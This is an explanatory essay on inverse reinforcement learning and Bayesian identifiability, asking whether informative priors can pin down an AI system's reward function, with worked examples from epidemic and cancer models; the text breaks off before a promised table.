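# Can informative priors and prior sensitivity analysis identify an AI system's reward function from its behaviour?

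## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour, and when is it identifiable?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from a record of an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, which gives a number to what the agent does or to where it ends up, and a training procedure looks for behaviour that accumulates as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the IRL problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. One of them gives zero to everything, so all behaviour is optimal under it.

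The idea has nonetheless found many uses. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a project that recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres, and others that predict taxi routes. Economists work on the same problem when they try to infer what workers value from their choices between job offers.

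### Two rooms and two buttons

We can define the basic terms with a small example. An agent moves between two rooms, A and B, each with two buttons. Button X leaves the agent where it is, and button Y moves it to the other room. The rooms are the *states* and the buttons are the *actions*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. Here they are all 0 or 1, but if button Y jammed one time in ten, pressing it in room A would lead to B with probability 0.9.

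The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, action or transition (a state, an action and the state that follows). For example, an agent might get 1 for every step that ends in room B and 0 for every step that ends in room A. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If it is 0.9, a reward one step later is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps later by 0.81, so an agent that goes straight to B and stays there for ever gets a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Staying in A for one step first would reduce the total to 9. A *policy* gives the probabilities with which the agent takes each action in each state, so it describes the agent's complete behaviour in one environment. The best policy for this reward is always to press Y in room A and X in room B.

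To go backwards from policy to reward, an observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the one produces the other. The simplest is exact optimality, under which the agent never presses a worse button. That throws away a lot. A reward of 1 for room B and a reward of 50 produce the same flawless behaviour, so nobody could tell how much the agent cares. The alternative is some kind of noisy optimality. One common version is the *soft-optimal policy*, which maximises reward plus entropy, entropy being a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Better actions are then more likely, but none is certain. If room B is worth *w* per step and entropy has a weight of 1, the two-room agent presses the button that leads to B (or keeps it there) with probability

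$$\frac{e^{w}}{1+e^{w}}.$$

That is 73% when *w* is 1 and 88% when *w* is 2. We can now use the agent's mistakes to infer how strong its preference is, but the scale of the inferred reward depends on the behavioural model. If we halve the weight on entropy, the same 73% implies a reward half as large.

Econometricians derived this formula from a different model, in which the agent always picks the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees but the observer doesn't. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under matching normalisations, the two models imply exactly the same distribution of behaviour. So no record of choices can show whether an agent varies its actions for the sake of variety or because its payoffs vary randomly.

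Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of these models is literally true of people. An AI system need not obey them either. If the behavioural model is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong however much data there is. This problem adds to the ambiguity discussed here, which remains even when the behavioural model is right.

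### Why apply this to an AI system?

The developers of an AI system usually know what reward they trained it on, but that reward constrains behaviour only in the situations that came up in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar. An agent that reliably reaches the red cross could be pursuing redness, crosses, or only the combination, so its training does not determine whether it should prefer a red ring or a black cross.

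Even so, the agents had fairly orderly preferences. Brown and Young tested 108 of them on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairings to fit a score for each object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pairing. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shape tended to matter more than colour. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict an agent's behaviour from a few numbers, but the test was fairly easy. Each object appears in 23 pairings, so an object in a held-out pairing had almost certainly appeared in the fitting data too.

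For language models, the case rests on the same gap between training and use. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, point out that training shapes a model's objectives without stating them explicitly, which makes failures hard to anticipate. An auditor can observe a model in only a limited number of situations and wants to know what it will do in others. But *IR$^3$* (2026), which tries to reconstruct the objectives of trained language models, notes that IRL has so far seen little use in auditing them after training.

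### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Suppose the observer knows that the two-room agent is soft-optimal. The observer is considering two reward functions, one that gives a reward of 1 for ending a step in room B and one that gives 1 for ending it in room A. The agent starts in A and presses Y, X, X. The *likelihood* of a reward function is the probability of the observed data under that function. Each press has probability 0.73 under the room-B reward, so the likelihood of that reward is 0.73³, or about 0.39. Under the room-A reward each press has probability 0.27, so the likelihood is about 0.02.

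A *prior* is a probability distribution over the candidates before the data come in. The *posterior* is the distribution afterwards, and Bayes' theorem says how to get it:

$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \text{reward}) \times p(\text{reward}).$$

If each reward has a prior probability of one half, three presses towards B raise the posterior probability of the room-B reward to 95%. Each further press towards B multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

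Another candidate gives a reward of 1 for pressing Y in room A or X in room B, regardless of where the press leads. In this building those are exactly the presses that end in room B, so the agent's policy is the same as under the room-B reward, and so is the likelihood of any sequence of presses, however long.

### Identifiable, and in what sense

A quantity is *identifiable* if no two of its values give the same distribution of data. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) states the condition in symbols, with *φ* for the parameters and *Y* for the data:

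$$p_{\phi_1}(Y) = p_{\phi_2}(Y) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_1 = \phi_2.$$

The reward for room B and the reward for the buttons violate it. They belong to the same *identified set*, the set of all values that fit unlimited data equally well. An identified set can be small. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for systems biologists, considers a curve that is the sum of two exponential decays. Swapping the two decay rates does not change the curve, so perfect data narrow the rates down to one pair, in either order. For rewards, the identified set is infinite under any of the usual behavioural models. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace to Russell in 1998 the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

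A parameter is *structurally* non-identifiable when more than one value would fit even unlimited data. This problem is easy to mistake for a bug or a poor optimiser. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) warns against that mistake and treats the problem as a property of the model together with the measurement scheme. Its example is a model with two linked compartments. The parameters have unique values when the central compartment is observed, but when the peripheral one is observed instead, each solution is unique only among nearby values, and another may exist farther away.

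*Practical* non-identifiability results from a shortage of data. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition, but the one in Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), *On structural and practical identifiability*, is usable: a parameter is practically non-identifiable if its confidence interval is infinite now but would become finite with more measurements of the same kind. For the two-room agent, if the first three presses all favour room B, the likelihood keeps rising as *w* rises, so the data set no upper limit on how much the agent values the room. After 300 presses, of which 219 favour B, the estimate of *w* is about 1, give or take 0.25, but the presses still don't separate the value of the room from the value of the buttons.

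For epidemic models, *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) recommends collecting more data or reducing measurement error when the non-identifiability is practical, and changing the model or observing something new when it is structural. It does not list prior knowledge as a remedy for either.

### How much identification is enough?

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Someone who wants only to copy the agent in the same building can use either reward, or copy the policy directly. Skalse and Abate show more generally that if the data come from a soft-optimal policy, every reward function in the identified set ranks all possible policies in that environment in the same order. The ambiguity is therefore harmless in that environment.

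Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires more. If an electrician swaps the wires, X now makes the agent switch rooms and Y makes it stay. The table shows which room each agent favours after the swap.

| Reward function | Probability of Y, X, X in the original building | Favoured room, original wiring | Favoured room, wires swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ending in B | 0.39 | B | B |
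| 1 for ending in A | 0.02 | A | A |
| 1 for pressing Y in A or X in B | 0.39 | B | A |

Two reward functions that no amount of observation could distinguish now send the agent to opposite rooms. This is a problem because a reward function is supposed to be especially useful in new environments. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and Arora and Doshi likewise argue that a reward still applies after changes in the environment that would make a policy useless. This is true of the agent's true reward, but not necessarily of a reward that an observer has picked from the identified set.

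Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change, however slightly and even in a single state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. This measure is built to track the worst loss from optimising one reward when the other is true. But the result is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including very strange ones. It leaves open how well an observer would do if they had good reason to rule the strange ones out.

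Learning what the system is after is even more demanding. Suppose room B contains a battery charger. Swapping the wires distinguishes an agent that values the room from one that values the buttons, but not from one that values the charger. This difference doesn't affect a forecast for the rewired building, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the agent is after, because somebody may later move the charger. Even then, the exact numbers need not be unique. Adding 5 to every reward changes no choice for an agent that runs for ever, so being unable to detect it doesn't matter. In Skalse and Abate's general test, ambiguity is acceptable for a given use of the reward if every reward function in the identified set gives the same answer for that use.

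### The question in two parts

Disease modellers face a similar problem, since different combinations of parameters can reproduce the same figures for how common an infection is. They often use an *informative prior*, a distribution that brings outside knowledge about a parameter into the analysis, and *prior sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the inference under other reasonable priors to see how much the conclusions change. Both methods can also be used in IRL. Bou and colleagues already put a prior on a language model's reward, though it favours no feature over another, and they treat the width of the posterior as a direct measure of non-identifiability.

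Wieland and colleagues warn that informative priors make the computation well behaved in structurally non-identifiable models but "mask the problem", and that modellers should use them only when they reflect real knowledge. In the two-room building, an observer might have grounds to think that agents care about rooms more often than about buttons. The posterior will then favour the room, however many presses the observer records. The remaining questions are whether this counts as having found the agent's reward, and whether a sensitivity analysis, which reruns the inference with different priors, would reveal the cases where it does not.

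## What do informative priors do for a disease model that its data cannot pin down?

The susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model is one of the simplest models of an infectious disease. It describes diseases that people can catch again as soon as they recover, such as some bacterial infections. Semochkina and Walsh (2025) use it in *Incorporating Additional Evidence as Prior Information to Resolve Non-Identifiability* to teach disease modellers how informative priors can help when many parameter values fit the same data.

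The model has three parameters. An infected person meets *c* people a day, infects each susceptible one with probability *p*, and stays infectious for *d* days on average. The transmission rate is β = *cp* and the recovery rate is γ = 1/*d*. If *S* and *I* are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the infected share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I.$$

It stops changing when new infections balance recoveries, which happens when β*S* = γ. Since *S* = 1 − *I*, the steady infected share is

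$$I^* = 1-\frac{\gamma}{\beta} = 1-\frac{1}{cpd}.$$

The tutorial's only observation is that 15,000 out of 25,000 people are infected in this steady phase. (One sentence of the tutorial swaps the infected and susceptible shares, but the count is clear.) An infected share of 60% means that *cpd* = 2.5. This product is the *basic reproduction number*, the number of people one infected person would infect if everybody else were susceptible. Ten meetings a day, a 5% chance of infection and five infectious days give 2.5, but so do ten meetings a day, a 1.25% chance and 20 days. A larger survey would measure the product more precisely, but it would not separate the three factors.

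Which parameters can be estimated depends on when the disease was observed. Alahmadi, Belet and colleagues (2020), in *Influencing public health policy with data-informed mathematical models of infectious diseases*, note that the early growth of an epidemic reveals only the difference β − γ. The steady infected share reveals only their ratio. Someone with both could work out β and γ. For example, with a reproduction number of 2.5, early infections would double about every 0.9 days if people were infectious for two days, and about every nine days if they were infectious for 20. But even both measurements could not separate *c* from *p*, because they enter the model only as a product.

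### Why the duration matters

Suppose a health authority can test and treat people so that nobody stays infectious for more than three days. For simplicity, assume every untreated infection lasts exactly *d* days. The table shows what testing and treatment would achieve.

| Infectious period without treatment | Transmission rate per day | Infected share now | Reproduction number with the three-day cap | Long-run infected share with the cap |
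|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.25 | 60% | 2.5 | 60% |
| 5 days | 0.5 | 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 20 days | 0.125 | 60% | 0.375 | 0% |

If people recover after two days anyway, the programme is a waste of money. If they would otherwise be infectious for 20 days, it ends the disease, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other. The tutorial's equations, however, imply that durations vary from person to person, with some infections lasting much longer than average. The cap would then help a little even if the average were two days, cutting the reproduction number to about 1.9. If the average were 20 days, it would cut the number to about 0.35. Whether to fund the programme therefore still depends on the average duration, which the infected count does not provide.

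Basu and Andrews (2013), in *Complexity in Mathematical Models of Public Health Policies*, give a similar example for HIV. A modeller knows only that a typical person infects six others during the acute phase just after infection. That could mean six infections a month for one month or two a month for three months. Treatment that starts after one month prevents none of these infections in the first case and four in the second. Basu and Andrews add that if the modeller lets the acute phase last anywhere from one to five months, the average result of the calibration is three months, which is just the midpoint of the range. The modeller may have meant the range to be neutral, but it produces a forecast of four infections averted per person.

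### What the tutorial's priors did

Semochkina and Walsh recommend fitting the model with vague priors first and looking for parameters that remain undetermined or that move together. The modeller then looks for outside evidence on those parameters, expresses it as a prior and fits the model again.

They fit the model with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible values of *c*, *p* and *d*. At each step it proposes new values, runs the disease model with them, and accepts or rejects them according to how well they agree with the data and the prior. After enough steps, the walk should have visited each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Modellers usually run several of these walks, or chains, and check whether they agree. The Gelman-Rubin statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to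 1 when the chains agree.

With uniform priors, the statistic was 2.58, so the chains had not converged. Semochkina and Walsh then gave *c* a normal prior with mean 9 and standard deviation 1, and *p* a normal prior with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.01. The statistic fell to 1.05.

These priors put the transmission rate at about 0.54 a day. Since *cpd* must equal 2.5, the infectious period is about 4.6 days, give or take 20%. This estimate can be used to predict that the three-day cap would cut the infected share from 60% to about 38%. But the posteriors for *c* and *p* were "very close to the imposed priors", which Semochkina and Walsh take as a sign that the data contain little or no information about either.

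Their sensitivity analysis confirms this. With a second pair of priors, with a mean of 5 for *c* and 0.1 for *p*, the posteriors again ended up close to the priors. They report that the estimates depend strongly on the choice of prior and that the data do not constrain them enough.

The two pairs of priors imply similar infectious periods, about 4.6 and 5 days, because their means multiply to 0.54 and 0.50. The second pair is vaguer, so its estimate of the duration would be much less certain. A health authority that cared only about the duration might still conclude from these two runs that five days was a fairly safe estimate. To see how little the data constrain the duration, the modeller would need priors whose means multiply to different values. For example, nine meetings a day with an infection probability of 0.014 fit the 60% just as well and imply 20 days.

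### Why a converged sampler proves little

The tutorial treats a failure to converge as a symptom of non-identifiability, and it often is one, but convergence doesn't show that a parameter is identifiable. The Gelman-Rubin statistic measures whether the chains are sampling the same posterior, which they can do even when that posterior comes almost entirely from the prior. If we threw away the infection data and sampled *c* from its normal prior alone, the chains would still converge.

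The uniform priors had no upper limits, and the values with *cpd* = 2.5 form an endless ridge, so the chains had no proper posterior distribution to converge to. Priors concentrated on a limited region fix this whether or not they are accurate. For example, a prior centred on 90 meetings a day would also have fixed it, even though it would have implied that people recover in about 11 hours.

*Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (Ward, Deardon and Schmidt, 2025) shows the same thing in a much larger model, which was fitted to the first two waves of COVID-19 in Miami and Montréal and allows for undetected infections. The paper states that the model needs strong priors on how quickly people recover or enter hospital, because fast transmission with short infections can produce the same reproduction number as slow transmission with long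 ones. The paper's convergence test, a Gelman-Rubin statistic below 1.1, can't detect this dependence on the priors.

Comparing the posterior with the prior is more revealing. Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence*, fitted models of New York City in which people cut their contacts as infections rise. For each model they drew 500,000 sets of parameter values from broad priors and kept the 2,500 that best reproduced weekly cases between June and December 2020. The version with a single transmission rate followed the three waves well, but the posteriors for the behavioural parameters were only slightly narrower than the priors. High transmission with an early response to the epidemic was hard to distinguish from lower transmission with a later response. The data raised the probability that the response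 had become less sharp with each wave only from 17% to 18%.

Barboza and colleagues then imposed a prior under which the response had to weaken from wave to wave, and the model's typical error fell by 16%. They reject the interpretation that New Yorkers really had become less responsive, because the prior built in that pattern before the model was fitted to the data. They describe the prior as regularisation, meaning a constraint that steadies the fit. So a better fit under an informative prior doesn't prove that the prior is true, either.

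The problem is easier to see with simulated data, because the modeller knows the true parameter values. In *Identifiability and model misspecification for modelling recurrent infections* (2026), the errors in the unidentifiable parameters ranged across the whole prior.

### A model whose posteriors moved

The tutorial's second example is harder to interpret. Its model simulates individual women who may catch human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of cervical cancer. An infection can clear or progress through precancerous stages to cancer, and the precancerous stages can regress. The model has 26 parameters, many of which multiply the chances of moving between stages. Semochkina and Walsh calibrated it to 31 targets for Ireland.

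The chains again failed to converge with uniform priors, but they converged with vague but proper priors based on an earlier synthesis of the evidence. This time the posteriors that the tutorial highlights differ from the priors, some of them greatly. For example, the multiplier for progression from severe precancer to local cancer, for one high-risk type of the virus, had a vague prior and a sharply peaked posterior.

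A posterior far from its own prior doesn't show that the data identified the parameter, because the priors on other parameters can also move it. Semochkina and Walsh suggest that this happened here. In the tutorial's SIS model, the infectious period had no informative prior, but the priors on *c* and *p* restricted its possible values enough to give it a narrow posterior.

The data probably helped more here than in the SIS model. The 31 targets include five prevalences and eight durations of infection, such as an average of 12.9 months for HPV type 16 in women under 30. The SIS calibration had a prevalence and no duration. But the tutorial does not separate the effect of the targets from that of the priors, and some ambiguity seems to have remained. In the preprint's appendix, a different way of running the calibration gave much higher values for several transitions, including two of the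 final steps to cancer. Semochkina and Walsh present this as an example of different parameter values giving similar results.

We also can't learn much about the priors from the model's good fit. Its total error was about 20, compared with 122 for an earlier calibration method, but Semochkina and Walsh report that every version of their method did about as well, including the one with uniform priors.

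Semochkina and Walsh nonetheless conclude that informative priors resolve the problem. They argue mainly that a prior can be any information the calibration data lack, not only a belief that somebody held before seeing the data. If nobody has recorded how long an illness lasts locally, studies from other countries may supply the duration, and a modeller who ignored them would give policymakers needlessly vague forecasts. They also cite Neath and Samaniego, who found in 1997 that updating on data can improve greatly on the prior estimate of a non-identifiable parameter, while the possible harm is bounded.

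This is a good argument for using priors. If foreign studies show that an illness lasts five days, the modeller should use five days. But "resolve" overstates what happens to the original data. The infected count gives only the product *cpd*. The value of *d* comes from the foreign studies, and the count is no more informative about *d* than it was before. As with the room and the buttons, more data of the same kind would not change the prior's relative probabilities among values that fit equally well. The looser usage is still common. *Microbial Primer* (2026), an introduction to Bayesian methods for microbiologists, also describes informative priors as resolving identifiability when growth data cannot separate an alga's growth rate from its death rate.

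### Adding another observation

When data cannot determine a disease model's parameters, Basu and Andrews suggest collecting more data, using a simpler model, or exploring how much the results could differ under alternative parameter values. They do not recommend priors for this problem.

In *Nonidentifiability in Model Calibration and Implications for Medical Decision Making* (2018), Alarid-Escudero and colleagues tried both the first and the last of these on a three-state model of cancer survival. When they fitted the model only to survival figures, two different sets of parameter values fitted about equally well. They then used each set to predict the benefit of a hypothetical treatment and got a gain of 0.67 years of life from one and 0.31 years from the other. That difference could change whether the treatment was worth paying for.

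This could happen in a disease with two stages, where patients spend an average of one year in the first stage and four years in the second. If we swap the two averages, survival can look exactly the same because the total time is the same. But a drug that doubles the time spent in the first stage adds one year of life in the original version and four in the swapped one. We need to know how many patients are in each stage to tell the two versions apart.

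Alarid-Escudero and colleagues did something close to this next, adding the ratio between the two living states over time as a second calibration target. The model became identifiable, and the likelihood now had one peak instead of two. The collinearity index, which measures how far changing one parameter can cancel the effects of changing another, fell to 3.5.

Recent work on epidemics has found similar gains from extra data. In *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* (2026), an Ebola model was structurally identifiable from new infections, hospital admissions and deaths together, but not when the deaths were missing. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, study a model in which recovered people become immune. They prove that reported cases cannot separate the transmission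 rate β, the fraction of infections reported *r*, and the fraction of people already immune *m*. The case curve fixes only

$$\frac{\beta}{r} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta(1-m).$$

An epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.9, 30% of people immune and 40% of infections reported therefore has the same case curve as one with a reproduction number of 1.33, nobody immune and 28% reported. (The paper prints 1.14 and 24% for the second epidemic, which does not satisfy its own second condition.)

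Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 such epidemics in a population of 10,000 and added a random survey of 1,000 people. When the survey measured immunity at the start, the estimated reproduction number averaged 1.88, close to the true 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Measuring the reported fraction among people infected at the peak also made the model identifiable, but the standard deviation was about three times as large, at 0.29, because relatively few people are infected at any one time.

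They did not estimate the recovery rate at all. They took it as known, for example from clinical data.

### Measuring the duration in patients

Clinical data make many disease priors credible. A doctor can follow patients and record when they recover, without knowing how often they meet other people or what fraction of the population is infected. This measurement doesn't rely on the transmission model, so the model's ambiguity doesn't affect it. Semochkina and Walsh suggest monitoring individual cases to find out how long recovery takes.

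A small study of how long infections last would help considerably in predicting the effect of the three-day cap. Even if durations vary as widely as the SIS equations imply, following 50 patients would give the average with a standard error of about 14%, easily enough to distinguish two days from five or 20. It makes little difference whether the modeller enters the result as a prior or as another calibration target. The study would not separate *c* from *p*, but only their product matters for the cap. Predicting the effect of a rule limiting people to five meetings a day would require separate values for the two.

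The outside information also has to concern a quantity that the data don't already determine. For a hypothetical measles outbreak at a school, the tutorial suggests that experts might supply a reproduction number of about 2.5. In the SIS example that would add nothing, since the infected share already gives the reproduction number. The tutorial's other suggested prior, based on the known duration of measles, is the useful one. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that experts often find it hard to put numbers on a model's parameters and know more about observable things, such as an outbreak's peak or length. But that kind of knowledge can't distinguish between two sets of parameters that produce the same outbreak.

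Modellers often take such measurements from earlier work with little comment. *Coalescent Inference for Epidemics with Latent Periods* (2025) could not identify the average latent or infectious period from the family tree of a virus. It notes that most models for estimating the effective reproduction number use earlier analyses to fix the generation time, the gap between one infection and the next in a chain. Ward and colleagues took an average hospital stay of 15 days from published research.

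Their prior for undetected infections has a weaker basis. They used estimates for the whole of Florida to set the probability that an infection in Miami was detected, which gave 12% for the first wave. They gave the prior a standard deviation of only about a third of a percentage point, because the model needed a strong prior to be identifiable. It is unlikely that anyone knew the Miami figure that precisely. The effect may be small here, since their simulations gave similar reproduction numbers even when the model ignored undetected infections.

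Overconfidence in outside knowledge can produce intervals that miss the true value too often. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (2026) tested intervals that should contain the true value about 90% of the time. When the method treated outside knowledge as accurate to within 5%, the intervals contained the true value in only 59% of the test epidemics. Allowing for an error of 20% raised this to 89.9%.

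Sometimes the data needed to set a prior don't exist. *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* (2026) models an eye infection using two kinds of diagnostic test, so it has to account for how often each gives the wrong answer. Earlier studies had measured this for one test, but no comparable data existed for the other in that setting, so the modellers gave both tests the same prior.

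## Does a prior make a parameter identifiable, or only its posterior narrow?

A prior can narrow the posterior of a parameter that the data do not identify, but it makes the parameter identifiable only if it rules out the rival values altogether. This follows from algebra, and the same algebra is why data can shift the posterior of an unidentifiable parameter, sometimes by a lot.

Suppose a health agency tests a large random sample of people for an infection that comes in two strains, A and B, which never occur together. The test detects both strains but can't tell them apart. Let φ be the share of the population with the infection and λ the share with strain A. If φ is 40%, the agency should expect the same test results whether strain A causes all of the infections or none of them. (The mathematics comes from an example in Wesley Johnson and Timothy Hanson's comment on Gustafson's *On Model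 Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (2005).)

### Splitting the parameters in two

In general, let φ stand for whatever the distribution of the data depends on, and λ for the rest of the parameters. In the SIS tutorial, φ is the product *cpd*, and λ could be *c* and *p*. The likelihood is then *p*(data | φ), with no λ in it. We can write any prior as *p*(φ) *p*(λ | φ), so Bayes' theorem gives

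$$p(\varphi, \lambda \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(\text{data} \mid \varphi)\, p(\varphi)\, p(\lambda \mid \varphi).$$

The first two terms on the right are just the ingredients of the posterior for φ. Therefore

$$p(\varphi, \lambda \mid \text{data}) = p(\varphi \mid \text{data})\; p(\lambda \mid \varphi).$$

The data appear only in the first factor. The second is the prior on λ given φ, which no amount of data changes. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, credits Dawid with making this a definition in 1979, under which λ is non-identifiable if the data add nothing about λ once φ is known.

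According to the review, when a prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, the posterior also exists only if both factors are proper. In the SIS tutorial, the unlimited uniform priors made the second factor improper.

To get the posterior for λ alone, we average the second factor over the remaining uncertainty about φ:

$$p(\lambda \mid \text{data}) = \int p(\lambda \mid \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid \text{data})\, d\varphi.$$

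The data can change the posterior for λ if the prior links λ to φ. Gustafson calls this *indirect learning*. Suppose the agency initially treats every division of the population into strain A, strain B and uninfected as equally likely. Its prior for λ then has a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 24 points. If a very large survey finds that 40% of people have the infection, the posterior for λ is uniform between 0 and 40%, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard deviation is about half what it was, even though the test can't tell the strains apart.

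The 40% ceiling for strain A doesn't depend on the prior, because strain A can't infect more people than the two strains together. But the 20% estimate comes from the agency's assumption that strain A's share of the infections was equally likely to take any value. An agency that expected strain A to dominate would get a higher estimate from the same survey.

The indirect learning does not extend to the share λ/φ itself. Its prior was uniform between 0 and 1, and its posterior is still uniform after a million tests. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, explains that a proper prior always makes it possible to analyse a non-identified model, but that for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. The modeller may not have plotted those quantities, and a reader who saw only a plot of λ would think the agency had learned a good deal about strain A from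 the survey.

The two-room agent works the same way. Suppose the observer gives a prior probability of one third each to the room-A reward, the room-B reward and the reward for pressing the buttons that lead to B. After the presses Y, X, X, the probabilities of the room-B reward and the button reward each rise from 33% to 49%, and with more such presses they approach 50%. If the prior had made the room-B reward three times as likely as the button reward, the probability of the room-B reward would approach 75% with the same presses.

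San Martín and González (2010) work through an example with this structure in *Bayesian identifiability*. They argue that the data update only the combined probability of the two indistinguishable candidates, and that the prior alone determines how it is divided between them. They would merge the two into one candidate rather than report separate probabilities.

### What unlimited data leave behind

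As the sample grows, the posterior for φ closes in on the true value, φ₀. The posterior for λ therefore settles on *p*(λ | φ₀) and narrows no further. Gustafson uses this to work out how large the error of a posterior mean will be in a large sample of size *n*:

$$\text{typical error} \approx \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \frac{V}{n}}.$$

*V* measures the random variation in the data. The second term shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The bias is the distance between the truth and the prior's mean given φ, and it doesn't depend on *n*. If strain A infects 35% of the population, the agency's estimate will end up 15 points too low, however much data it collects.

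A prior can remove the ambiguity only by ruling out all but one of the values that fit the data equally well. San Martín and González consider observations from a normal distribution whose mean is the absolute value of a parameter *a*. The data can show that *a* is either 5 or −5, but not which. If the prior makes 5 a thousand times as likely as −5, the odds stay at a thousand to one however much data is collected, and *a* is still not identified. If the prior gives all negative values a probability of zero, *a* is identified, but only because the modeller has assumed its sign. San Martín and González call such constraints dogmatic.

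Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, agree that this kind of identification is artificial in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. But they find a less artificial kind in some models where the data identify infinitely many quantities, such as every point on a curve. If λ describes the process that generated the curve, for example how rough its curves tend to be, one complete curve can determine λ. The factorisation still holds, with *p*(λ | φ) concentrated on a single value. However, the inferred λ is only as reliable as the assumption about how the curve arose.

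### The argument over the word

In 1971, Lindley remarked in passing that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". With a proper prior, the posterior always exists, so the analyst can make forecasts and decisions as usual, whereas a classical statistician may have no unique estimate to report. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) similarly argues that a Bayesian can compute a posterior for any quantity in a fully specified model. But it adds that some uncertainty will generally remain even with infinite data, unless the prior restricts the model enough to make it identifiable.

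Kadane argued a few years after Lindley that identification is a property of the likelihood and is therefore the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians. On this view, whether observations could ever distinguish two parameter values depends on the model and the measurements, not on the analyst's beliefs.

Gelman (2014), in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, offered a much weaker criterion, that a Bayesian model is identified in the broadest sense if its posterior is proper. But he was uncomfortable with the case where a parameter between 0 and 1 has a proper prior and the data carry no information about it. The posterior is then the same as the prior and therefore proper, yet he wrote that the parameter "sounds nonidentified to me". His colleague Ben Goodrich objected that the word "identified" adds nothing if an improper posterior rules out Bayesian inference anyway.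 Radford Neal, a statistician who commented on the post, saw no reason to abandon the usual definition, since the term "improper posterior" already covered that case.

Gelman preferred to use a sliding scale instead, based on how far the posterior has moved from the prior, because people fit models to the data they have, and a parameter that is identifiable in principle may still be hopeless to estimate from a small sample. But on this scale, λ in the strain example would score fairly well and λ/φ would score zero, though neither is identified. In the comments, Gelman agreed to stop using the word in a Bayesian context.

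Lindley and Kadane agree on the algebra. The agency can compute a posterior for strain A, as Lindley said, but Kadane was right that the survey can't show how common the strain is. Kadane's usage is more helpful to someone deciding what to do next, because it depends on whether collecting more of the same data would settle the matter.

### When updating makes an estimate worse

If λ is unidentifiable, updating on data can make its estimate worse. Neath and Samaniego (1997), in *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models*, showed that a posterior estimate can be further from the truth than the prior estimate, even as the sample grows to infinity.

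This can easily happen to the health agency. Its estimate for strain A was 33% before the survey and 20% afterwards. If strain A really infects 10% of the population, the survey cuts the error from 23 points to 10. But if it infects 35%, the error grows from 2 points to 15, because the agency correctly learned that infection was rarer than it expected but wrongly inferred that strain A was rarer too. With φ at 40%, updating reduces the error as long as strain A causes less than two thirds of infections.

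The agency's own prior gives that a probability of two thirds, so it should expect to gain from updating. More generally, updating can't increase the squared error averaged over the prior. Neath and Samaniego asked a harder question: how well does updating do when the parameters have one particular true value? They studied in detail which priors lead to an improvement in a two-parameter binomial model, and concluded that updating tends to help.

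Gustafson found something similar in simulations of a more realistic problem. Two imperfect tests for the same condition give four possible combinations of results, enough to estimate three quantities. But the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, each test's sensitivity (the probability that it detects a real case) and each test's specificity (the probability that it clears a healthy person). One remedy is to split the population into two groups with different prevalences, which makes the model identifiable if the tests work equally well in both. Gustafson compared this with keeping the unidentified model and adding a crude prior that the tests are good but not perfect.

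He simulated 200 surveys of 2,000 people in each of two populations. In both populations, prevalence differed by seven percentage points between the groups. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated prevalence, and how often intervals meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so.

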